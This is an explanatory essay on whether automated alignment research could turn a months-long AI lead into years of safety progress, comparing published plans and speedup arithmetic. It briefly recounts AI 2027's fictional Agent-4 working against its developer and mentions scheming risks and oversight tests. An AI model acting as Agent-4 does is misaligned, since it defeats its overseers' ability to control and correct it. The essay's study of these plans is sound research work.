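# Whether automated alignment research can turn a short AI lead into years of safety work

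## What a lead is, and what it would mean to multiply it

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and finding out whether they do. Since at least 2023, people who work on AI safety have discussed a plan in which a company or country some months ahead of its rivals would stop or slow the advance of its AI systems and use the ones it already has to work on alignment. It would resume before a rival overtook it. If the systems did research many times faster than people do, a few months might produce years' worth of progress.

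Finnveden (2023), in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, described a "cautious coalition" of developers that keeps up with its competitors until going further would carry a significant risk of its AI systems taking control from people. It then stops advancing those systems and turns all its effort to alignment. Finnveden offered this as a simple model and noted that a real leader should become careful gradually, losing some of its lead along the way. In a later version, from the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a responsible company spends most of its lead during a pause and holds some back, because whoever directs the work afterwards will also need time to proceed safely. According to the distillation, even a company that followed the roadmap would arguably be more likely than not to lose control to misaligned AI.

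### Two kinds of research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever their aims, while alignment research is about the aims themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. He thinks the hard part is generalization, since a more able system will meet situations it wasn't trained in.

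Some of this work looks like ordinary science. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, for instance, AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the results were scored on public benchmarks. Other work is conceptual, such as deciding what to measure and why, and people judge it mainly by argument. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating the first kind of work and a weaker record of evaluating work they can only think about. A single speedup figure for "alignment research" therefore averages over tasks that AI may speed up by very different amounts.

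The line between alignment and capabilities research is also blurry. Pachocki's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. It came out of alignment work and was also key to making the early AI assistants. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. That seems too strong for the present purpose, since paying for a test for deception is still different from paying for a larger training run. But a leader that promised to stop capabilities research and continue alignment research would face many borderline cases.

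Companies expect AI to do both capabilities and alignment research because the daily work is so similar: writing code, running experiments on models, and reading the results. OpenAI says the AI researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 will "further progress on deep learning and alignment" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Finnveden likewise expects AI systems to become useful for alignment around when they become better at capabilities research. He writes that once they can speed up alignment more than threefold, superintelligence (AI far more able than people) will be months or years away.

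The order of progress matters because developers need alignment methods good enough for a given system before they build or use it. A sufficiently able system with the wrong aims may not let them correct the mistake. Pachocki concedes that alignment may not advance sufficiently faster than general intelligence. Finnveden hopes that systems somewhat below human level will be easier to align than systems far above it, and that large numbers of the weaker systems could do the research needed to align the stronger ones. The pause is meant to give the weaker systems time to finish that research.

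### Six months at tenfold

A lead is the calendar time a follower would need to reach the leader's present level of AI capability. It depends on both how far behind the follower is and how fast it will move. In Finnveden's model, the leader keeps its lead as long as it leaks no technology and moves as fast as its competitors will move once they reach its position. If it stops advancing, the lead shrinks by a month each month. If it advances at half its followers' pace, a six-month lead lasts a year, but the leader can then put only part of its effort into alignment.

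Six months is a typical assumption for the length of a lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the leading company a lead of two to nine months in the plan where it acts without much government help, and the AI 2040 roadmap allows for one to twelve months.

The speedup, or multiplier, is research progress per calendar month with AI help, divided by progress per month without it. The proposal then rests on one multiplication:

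lead in months × speedup of alignment research = months of progress at the unaided human pace

If a leader is six months ahead and its AI systems make its alignment research ten times as fast, it could use those six months to do research that would otherwise take five years.

The same AI systems would speed up alignment research tenfold even if the company kept racing. The pause gives that research a fixed target, because the leader's most capable system stays the same while the five years of work are done. If the multiplier applies to one company's alignment team, the result is five years of that team's progress, which is much less than five years of the whole field's.

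The tenfold speedup of alignment research is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody has measured such a speedup, and it is not obvious how anyone would. Chen and colleagues, who work on the problem directly, acknowledge at the outset that it is hard to tell whether automation speeds progress toward aligned AI at all. They use benchmarks of known failures because those at least produce a number.

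### Why ten times the labour is not ten times the progress

Much of the confusion about such multipliers comes from using one word for three quantities. Researcher-years measure an amount of labour, with one researcher-year being the work a skilled human researcher does in a year. A labour speedup is the factor by which AI increases the labour going into research. A speedup of progress is the factor by which results arrive sooner, and only this quantity belongs in the multiplication above.

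They differ because research also uses up other things, above all computing power for experiments. A rough formula for the relation appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a staff survey about Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models:

speedup of progress = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

Because the exponents add up to one, ten times the labour with ten times the compute gives ten times the progress. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. "Labour speedup" here means the factor by which a company's staff would have to work faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally content to give up AI. According to Redwood Research, multiplying the number of staff is worth much less than multiplying their speed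 by the same factor.

Suppose the leader has 100 alignment researchers.

| Six months of work by the team | Researcher-years | Speedup of progress | Months of progress at the unaided pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Everyone ten times as fast, same compute | 500 | about 3.5 | about 21 |
| Ten times as many people, same compute | 500 | below 3.5 | below 21 |
| Everyone ten times as fast, ten times the compute | 500 | 10 | 60 |

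The last three rows show the same amount of labour. Divided among the original 100 people, 500 researcher-years is five years each, which makes it easy to mistake the labour figure for the progress figure. But if the tenfold speedup in the example applied only to labour, the six months would produce less than two years of progress.

The exponents are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. Redwood Research considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and the reverse as well. With compute fixed, the six months become about 30 months with the first pair and about 12 with the second. The formula describes research on AI capabilities, and nobody has fitted one for alignment, where some of the work needs large experiments and some needs hardly any. A leader that stopped its big training runs would also free a lot of compute for alignment, which would move it toward the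 bottom row of the table, although the AI researchers have to run on the same chips.

Researchers disagree about how much a very large increase in labour would speed up AI progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an economic framing in which adding labour alone eventually achieves very little if labour and compute are gross complements, meaning roughly that more of one is of little use without more of the other. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. They concluded that compute for experiments would probably hold progress back. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is more optimistic, and argues against the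 intuition that automation would not vastly speed up progress. It imagines 200,000 AI researchers, each matching the best human and running 50 times as fast, which is the raw labour of ten million people. Its best guess is that they would speed up progress by a factor of about 20.

Present-day figures show the same narrowing on a smaller scale. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and in *When AI builds itself* the company itself called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked out what it might imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard production function turns eight times the code into √8, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher.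 Redwood Research's exponent then turns 2.8 into about 1.8 times the research progress. So eight becomes less than two in a couple of steps, and Kwa gives reasons why even the 2.8 may be high. AI may write longer code for the same function, and people who can produce code cheaply produce some that they would never have bothered to write by hand. (Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.)

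METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the preceding year, the company's models had improved on its benchmark index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave the polls very little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same amount.

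The two figures have different baselines. The polls compare work with AI to work without any, while the index compares the past year with a period that ended in October 2025, when staff already had some AI help. Outsiders cannot investigate the gap much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, using twelve instead of two as the multiplier would have overstated the yield of a lead about sixfold. Both figures concern capabilities, and there is no comparable figure for alignment.

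### What the multiplication leaves out

Critics of the proposal, and some of its supporters, raise four further objections that would remain even if progress really did speed up tenfold.

Some steps in research take a fixed time. A training run has to finish before anyone can study the model it produces, and extra researchers do not make it finish sooner.

Skilled people also have to check the work. They need time to decide whether a result is right and whether to rely on it, and that time may grow with the volume of results unless they choose to trust the AI researchers outright.

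AI systems that speed up alignment research may speed up capabilities research by as much or more. If so, alignment gains on capabilities only while the leader holds back its capabilities research.

Followers will have AI researchers of their own. If the followers' pace doubles, a lead that is six months at their present pace shrinks to three months.

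## The speedups that published plans assume

Estimating how much safety work a lead would yield requires both the length of the lead and the speedup of alignment research. Published plans often give the lead but hardly ever the speedup, and when they include a large multiplier, it nearly always describes capabilities research.

### What the companies have published

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on a very large amount of compute, and use it to align superintelligence. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had already secured, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that share.

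OpenAI set the four-year deadline because it thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade. The announcement did not commit the company to holding a lead or to slowing its capabilities research while the automated researcher worked. It also did not specify a speedup. "Roughly human level" describes how good each automated researcher would be, and the compute limits how many could run at once. Together they give an amount of labour, but not how fast research would progress.

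OpenAI was more specific about how it would judge the results. People would evaluate the work with help from other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. Automated tools would search the models for bad behaviour and for signs of it in their internal workings. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned.

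In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, gave his personal view of what his company or a similar one would have to accomplish. It is a list of goals, so it is hard to turn into a time budget. A reply proposed a budget of more than three years between having AI systems that can replace human researchers and having to build substantially superhuman ones to stay competitive. That is several times longer than the six months in the running example.

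Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025 depends less on automation. Popa, Jain and colleagues (2025) divide the risks from very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on technical work. They acknowledge that AI could speed up AI research so much that people would have little calendar time to notice problems, and that AI systems might then have to take over more of the safety work. But automating safety research is not the plan's main aim. Its methods would apply whether or not the company had a lead, and people would judge the systems' output with help from AI.

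In more recent statements, OpenAI gives a target date for an AI researcher and Anthropic gives a count of merged code, but again neither includes a multiplier for alignment research.

### Multipliers for capabilities research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, made an AI lead part of the plan. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024, he predicted that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute, so this would speed up capabilities research at least tenfold. He wanted companies to be ready to give a large fraction of their compute to automated alignment research during that period. People would check the first, slightly superhuman systems as well as they could, and those systems would then help align their successors.

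Aschenbrenner did not separately estimate how much faster alignment research would go. The tenfold speedup in the running example is about the size of his figure for algorithms, applied to alignment. He did say that the lead would matter a great deal, contrasting a lead of a year or two with one of a month or two, and he wanted the United States to be able to spend part of a healthy lead on safety. If alignment research sped up tenfold, a two-month lead would yield 20 months of progress and a two-year lead would yield 20 years.

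In early 2025 a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* why there were so few detailed public plans. He thought it plausible that AI systems could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* around the same time.

Clymer advises a hypothetical responsible developer, Magma, to advance its systems aggressively until they make AI software research about three times as fast. Before then, Magma should spend most of its safety effort on preparation, such as improving security and learning how to get useful safety research out of AI. After that, more of the effort can go into the safety research itself. One good outcome would be trustworthy AI systems that make Magma's human safety researchers obsolete. Clymer uses the threefold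 speedup as a trigger for changing priorities. It applies to capabilities research and does not establish how many months of safety work Magma would get from a month of lead.

AI 2027, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote as a story in April 2025, has more explicit multipliers. They appear in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which covers the period in which AI systems go from automating coding to superintelligence. Its median estimate for the whole period is about one year, with wide error margins and assuming no increase in training compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI research would go 5 times as fast once a system can match an AI company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper. The multiplier rises to 25 for a system that matches the best human AI researchers, 250 for one far beyond them, and 2,000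 for superintelligence. These multipliers apply to the rate of progress, so they already allow for the limits that compute puts on labour, but they count only algorithmic progress.

By September 2027 in the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-4 that makes algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast, and its Chinese rival is around two months behind. At that speed, two months would bring more than eight years of progress at the normal pace. In the slowdown ending, one of the story's two, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is working against it. The company shuts the system down, goes back to older models and loses most of its lead. Its researchers and a group of outside experts then build a new series of systems whose reasoning people can read.

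OpenBrain cannot use its largest speedup for alignment, because that speedup comes from the system it has stopped trusting. The same could happen to any leading developer whose best AI researcher is the system that needs fixing. The ending still goes well, but the forecasters acknowledged that it relies on optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is, and they did not recommend it as a plan.

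The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has also become less confident about early speedups. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. A significant part of the change comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. This matters because a leader that is a few months ahead may have to start its pause with systems that can't yet fully automate coding.

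### Buying calendar time instead

Greenblatt orders his plans by how much political will exists to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is roughly the present situation, in which perhaps ten people at each company try to put safety measures in place with limited compute and little support from leadership. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated safety effort.

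Greenblatt tentatively estimates the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in more than time, since a world that could agree on Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways. He does not derive these estimates from a speedup of safety research. Researchers would have to work about 13 times as fast to fit ten years of work at the unaided human pace into nine months, and 60 times as fast to fit it into two months. Matching Plan A would take an even larger speedup, because its researchers would also have AI help during their ten years.

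The AI Futures Project, previously focused on forecasting, recommends a long delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo that month, summarize the aim as replacing a race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. Part of that decade is for solving alignment.

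Some people who discussed the scenario wanted even more time. One alternative, Plan S, aims for more than 25 years, and one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply could provide 15 to 30 years on their own. A plan with that much time doesn't need a large speedup, since 25 years of work at the ordinary human pace is already five times what the running example yields at a tenfold speedup.

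Plan A does need the time to be secure. Another participant objected that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would leave limits on giant data centres of little use. Someone replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, but the objector still thought them too weak because researchers would be free to share new ideas. The problem is worse for a company relying on a six-month lead, since a published shortcut could remove most of that lead at once.

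### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

AI 2040 also covers a world in which the governments do not act. It comes with over a dozen supplements on implementation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In one of them, the alignment roadmap, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project work out what a responsible company should do under Plan C. The roadmap is the closest thing in print to a detailed plan for using a short lead.

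They call it a "very rough draft" and ask people to treat it as internal research notes. They also expect companies to behave much less reasonably in practice, and they warn that takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome. That seems gloomier than Greenblatt's 2025 estimates of takeover risk, which put Plan C between Plan A at 7% and Plan D at about 45%. The two views are compatible if takeover is only the most likely of several outcomes, but the roadmap is not evidence that a short lead is enough.

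The leading company in the roadmap is one to twelve months ahead. It is willing to make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but leans towards going ahead. The plan has four phases.

Preparation lasts until AI systems more than triple the labour going into capabilities research, or can do virtually all of the job that a reasonably senior research engineer did in early 2025. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that until then AI will be neither a major danger by itself nor a transformative help with safety.

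In the second phase, AI systems become very useful for safety work but also capable enough that scheming is a serious concern. The company works on reducing that danger and on elicitation, which means getting AI systems to do safety research as well as they can. At some point in this phase, the systems reach the level of a superhuman coder, which the roadmap equates with fifteen times the labour in capabilities research.

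The third phase is the pause, which by default begins when the AI systems are capable enough that they could take over safety research and strategy if they were aligned. The company stops improving their general capabilities and works on making them trustworthy and better at safety research. It saves part of its lead for the fourth phase, after the handoff, when the AI systems manage the development of their successors while competitors are still trying to catch up.

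#### The estimate for safety research

Greenblatt and Larsen treat safety research as the product of labour, compute and judgement. They expect AI to multiply labour less in safety than in capabilities, because safety researchers are more confused about what needs doing and find it harder to check whether it has been done. Current systems are also better at coding and capabilities research than at safety work. But extra labour probably adds more to safety research than to capabilities research, because safety research depends less on compute.

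Greenblatt appears to estimate that safety research goes about three times as fast on average between the threefold and fifteenfold milestones. In one version, he calculates this by raising the capabilities speedup to the power of 0.6. Beyond the superhuman coder, he expects safety research to fall slightly further behind capabilities, though he is very uncertain.

With this figure in place of ten, the six months in the running example would yield 18 months of progress instead of 60. The roadmap's leads, which range from one month to twelve, would yield three months to three years of progress. Holding back one month of a six-month lead for after the handoff would reduce the 18 months of progress to 15.

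The estimate is an average over the second phase, before the pause begins, so it doesn't measure the speedup during the pause. The systems available then would be more capable, so safety research might go faster, but the roadmap has no figure for how much faster.

Larsen's 80% confidence interval for the speedup in capabilities research, at the level where the pause begins by default, is 5 to 100 times, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. At those speeds, six months would yield between two and a half and fifty years of research. That range is too wide to plan around, even if safety research kept up.

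A high value in Larsen's range could also be bad news for safety. The pause starts when the systems can do the safety work needed for a handoff, including conceptual research that is hard to check. If they are much worse at this work than at coding, they will already have sped up capabilities research enormously by the time they can do it. A hundredfold speedup at that point could mean that they learned to do safety research last.

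Larsen's range is also hard to compare with the fifteenfold milestone, which measures labour. With fifteen times the labour and fixed compute, Redwood Research's formula gives progress about 4.4 times as fast. This is close to the fivefold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for a superhuman coder, and it would put the fifteenfold milestone just below the bottom of Larsen's range. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the capabilities figures, although the forecasters know one another's work well and the formula's exponents are guesses. Greenblatt's threefold estimate is harder to place, because the roadmap doesn't always separate the labour in safety research from the resulting acceleration. If he meant labour, progress would speed up less than threefold.

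#### What the lead would pay for

Even in the months that the company devotes to safety, some of the AI labour would go to buying more time instead of to alignment. Greenblatt and Larsen make this a separate priority, especially in the second and third phases. AI systems could develop ways to verify an international agreement, show sceptical governments evidence of the risks, or do military research to help preserve the lead. If this work succeeded, the company would have more than its original one to twelve months. Until then, it would take AI labour away from alignment.

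The company could also stop advancing its systems, let rivals overtake it, put everything into safety, and pass the results to whichever company was then in front. The roadmap says this may look obviously right in hindsight, but that any chief executive is unlikely to allow it. It also warns that the new leader might not apply the methods properly. Another option is to emulate human brains in software so that people could work at AI speed, which might take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget. One author gives that estimate with very low confidence and considers the idea almost hopeless under Plan C.

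Until the handoff, people judge the research, mainly through tests they design. For conceptual work, they might give an AI system only what people knew in 2005 and have it come up with ideas about AI strategy that make sense in retrospect. They might have it try to rediscover theoretical work that human researchers have kept unpublished. Or they might have it design a rocket without testing any parts, so that it gets no feedback but people can easily see whether the rocket flies. The hope is that good reasoning in such cases carries over to alignment, where nobody can run the final test in advance.

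The authors say that building these tests and the experimental set-ups for the rest of the research could be most of the difficulty. Among the ways they list that it might go wrong, the methods might work but improve too slowly to be ready in time, a risk that depends directly on the lead. The methods might also fail while everyone believes they are working. After the handoff, the AI systems do virtually all of this judging, under conditions that Greenblatt discusses in a separate essay about deferring to AIs.

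### The plans side by side

| Plan | Lead | Speedup | What goes to safety | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment, 2023 | None; a four-year deadline | None | A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 | People with AI help, and tests on deliberately misaligned models |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Contrasts 1–2 years with 1–2 months | At least 10×, for algorithmic progress | Part of the lead, and a large fraction of compute if necessary | People first, then AI systems they have come to trust |
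| Clymer, 2025 | No fixed figure | 3×, for AI software research, as a trigger | Mostly preparation before the trigger, more research after it | People, until AI systems can replace them |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 (Popa and colleagues) | Does not depend on one | Does not depend on one | No set share | People with AI help |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending, 2025 | About 2 months | About 50×, for algorithmic progress, from a system the company then shuts down | Most of the lead | Company researchers and outside experts |
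| Plans A to D, 2025 (Greenblatt) | 10 years; 1–3 years; 2–9 months; none set aside | None behind the estimates of risk | The period named in A to C; limited compute in D | People, with a rapid handoff to AI in C |
| AI 2040 alignment roadmap, 2026 | 1–12 months | About 3×, for safety research before the pause; 5–100×, for capabilities research when it begins | Most of the lead | People using tests, until the handoff |

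Of these seven plans, only the AI 2040 roadmap relies on a figure for safety research. One researcher chose the figure by judgement, without fitting it to measurements of safety research, and in one version he scaled it down from an assumption about capabilities. It is less than a third of the tenfold speedup in the running example. The tenfold and fiftyfold figures elsewhere in the table apply to algorithmic progress, so a company that used them to plan its safety work would be assuming that safety research speeds up by the same amount.

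The number three is particularly easy to misread because the plans apply it to different quantities. Clymer uses it for the speed of AI software research, Greenblatt and Larsen for the labour in capabilities research at the end of their first phase, and Greenblatt again for the average speed of safety research in the second phase. Tripling capabilities labour would speed up capabilities progress by less than a factor of two on Redwood Research's formula, and tripling safety labour could speed up safety progress even less.

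People also judge the results in every row, at least at first, and the table gives no budget for their time. If the judging is slow, the leader may use up its months before it knows which results to rely on. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends several overlapping plans, so that some plan still works when many of the conditions behind the others turn out to be false. A plan to use a short lead depends on an unusual number of such conditions, since the leader must be willing to stop, its rivals must remain behind, and its AI systems must be both useful for safety research and safe enough to use. Of the plans here, the roadmap gives the most guidance on what to do if one of these conditions fails, and its authors would still much rather have the ten years.

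## How many researcher-years a month of lead could hold

Greenblatt and Larsen chose their speedup by judgement. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023), Finnveden instead worked out how many AI researchers the leader's chips could run and counted their labour.

### Finnveden's calculation

A language model produces text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. When the leader pauses, the chips that trained its best model become free to run copies of it. A companion post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, works out how much text they could produce. Suppose a developer trains a model with p parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on m tokens per parameter, and takes N seconds. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so the same chips can produce

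tokens per second = 3 × m × p / N

The post assumes a year of training on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, with 20 tokens per parameter. That would be enough to train a model with about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then run the model at about 23 million tokens a second, which Finnveden rounds to 20 million. Developers could run more copies of a larger model, because they would train it on more data and need more chips to finish in time.

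Finnveden then supposes that 100 tokens, ten from each of ten copies working in parallel, match one second of a human researcher's alignment work. At a guessed 50 tokens a second, each copy takes a fifth of a second, so the ten together act as one researcher working at five times human speed. Chips also run 24 hours a day while people work eight, which triples the output. Each AI researcher therefore does 15 months of work in a calendar month. Finnveden concludes that each month of lead corresponds to 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

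Finnveden's estimate of 15,000 AI researchers appears to be too low by a factor of three. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, 23 million tokens a second equal the output of 230,000 people working at once. Finnveden divides this by 15 because each AI researcher thinks five times as fast as a person and works three times as many hours. But working longer hours doesn't increase the tokens an AI researcher uses in any given second, so the divisor should be five, which gives 46,000. As a check, 15,000 groups of ten copies, with each copy running at 50 tokens a second, would produce only 7.5 million tokens a second, about a third of what the chips can supply.

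With the correction, a month of lead holds 690,000 researcher-months, or 57,500 researcher-years. Finnveden's own figures give 18,750 researcher-years. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, from the same year, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, who would need about 190 years to do 57,500 researcher-years of work.

### How many tokens a second of research takes

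Finnveden says he "more-or-less made up" the rate of 100 tokens per researcher-second. A month of lead holds 5,750 researcher-years if the true rate is 1,000, and 575,000 if it is 10. A commenter on the post added that a system needing 1,000 tokens or more per researcher-second would be harder to build, because it would have to produce between 50,000 and a million tokens before each piece of feedback and so would improve slowly.

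The first useful systems would probably need a lot of tokens. According to the companion post, the world could already produce far more tokens per second than it had AI researchers. If one token were worth a second of a researcher's time, AI research would be more than fully automated. So AI systems should overtake people's total contribution while each token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. They would make up for this by using more tokens to think for longer, split tasks into small pieces, or generate many solutions and pick one.

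This argument works only if speed and numbers can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will do most of the research until AI systems are good enough to take it over, and those systems will then outperform people by a huge margin. A leader would have little chance to have many weaker systems work on aligning the stronger ones.

There is now some data on the rate for software. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. That is 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work, so Finnveden's guess falls inside the range. Epoch AI also tried treating a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 8 tokens a second.

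Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. It also estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. At Finnveden's rate of 100 tokens per second of work, that equals the output of 6.6 million people working eight-hour days.

The agreement is weak evidence about alignment research, because the estimate covers only tasks that AI systems can already do. If a system cannot decide which experiment is worth running, giving it more tokens may not help. Finnveden acknowledges that AI systems will have different talents from people, and suggests that a better model might have AI automate tasks one at a time, with each task taking little compute once it is automated. The tasks still left to people would then limit the speed of research. *AI energy forecasts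 may be missing large-scale inference* calls the number of tokens per unit of useful work a "currently poorly measured variable", and there seem to be no measurements of it for conceptual alignment research.

### The same calculation with 2026 hardware

The leader in Finnveden's scenario has computing power equal to about a million H100s, an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, after growing about fourfold a year.

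Newer chips also produce text more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of all the chips from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation sold by the end of 2025. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model, they could produce about 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens of text to read, but only 500 million when it contains 128,000. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Scaled down to the computing power of a company the size of OpenAI, the range is 100 million to 4 billion tokens a second. At Finnveden's rate, that is 250,000 to 10 million researcher-years per month of lead.

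The lower end seems more realistic. AI researchers would have to keep long documents and large amounts of code in context, and a leader's best model is probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so each token would take more compute. The chips also have to run the experiments. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projected that a leading company in late 2027 would use about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Using 6% would reduce the 250,000 researcher-years to 15,000. A company that had paused its big training runs could use more than 6%.

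Individual copies have not become much faster. In spot checks reported in May 2026, Epoch AI found speeds of about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finnveden's guess of 50 tokens a second is still about right, so nearly all the extra labour since 2023 would come from running more copies in parallel.

### What extra workers add

Extra workers usually add less than the ones before them. They duplicate one another's efforts, spend time coordinating, and take on less promising ideas once others have taken the best. A simple way to represent this is

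speedup = s × n^λ

where s is how many times as fast each worker is, n is how many times as many workers there are, and λ is a power between zero and one. If λ is 1, nothing is lost. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed of research takes four times as many workers. The formula ignores limits on compute and the time spent waiting for experiments.

Nobody has measured λ for alignment research, but an estimate from September 2026 implies a value. It comes from an argument, based on Greenblatt's essays, for handing research over to AI systems early. The argument considers a leader whose rival may be only three months from runaway progress in AI software. Building very powerful AI safely might take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress, so the leader would need research to go 100 to 500 times as fast. AI systems could supply this, according to the argument, through three main factors:

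| Factor | Speedup |
|---|---|
| AI systems think 50 times as fast as people | 50 |
| 100,000 workers instead of 1,000 | 10–20 |
| Working at all hours | 3 |
| Product | 1,500–3,000 |

The product is three to six times the top of the 100–500 range. The first two factors alone are enough to reach 500, and the argument also includes unquantified gains from better coordination. The difference may be an allowance for delays and lost effort, but the argument's author doesn't explain it, and also warns against treating the model as rigorous.

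The second factor already allows for diminishing returns, since 100 times as many workers speed up research only 10- to 20-fold. If multiplying the number of workers by n speeds up research by a factor of n^λ, then λ is 0.5 for a 10-fold speedup and about 0.65 for a 20-fold one. Doubling the number of workers would then speed up research by 41% to 57%.

These powers greatly reduce what Finnveden's AI researchers could achieve. Suppose they replace a team of 100 people, and each does 15 months of work in a month:

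| Tokens per researcher-second | AI researchers | Researcher-years per month of lead | The team's progress per month of lead, with λ from 0.5 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 460,000 | 575,000 | 85–300 years |
| 100 | 46,000 | 57,500 | 27–67 years |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 5,750 | 8–15 years |

Without diminishing returns, the middle row would be 575 years. The figures with diminishing returns are smaller but still enormous, and they extrapolate λ a long way, from a guess about a hundredfold increase in workers to the middle row's 460-fold increase. But they show that errors in the number of workers matter less than they seem to. Correcting Finnveden's figure from 15,000 to 46,000 triples the labour but multiplies progress by only 1.7 to 2.

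### Whether each worker could be 50 times as fast

An error in the estimate of thinking speed matters more, because the speedup is proportional to that speed. If humans think at 8 tokens a second, an AI thinking 50 times as fast would produce about 400 tokens a second, roughly 7 to 14 times the speeds Epoch AI found in May.

Dean expected a leading company to reach 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, with about a million copies running mostly on specialized chips. Some developers may already be able to serve models that fast. In *MiMo-v2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, gainsurier (2026) shared a claim by the Chinese company Xiaomi that it could run a trillion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens a second. However, chips produce the most total text when they serve many copies at once, which slows each copy down. A leader that wanted faster researchers would usually have to accept fewer of them.

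At the speeds from May, AI systems produce text about four to seven times as fast as people think. Replacing the factor of 50 with four to seven lowers the product of the three factors from 1,500–3,000 to about 120–420, which happens to fall inside the claimed range.

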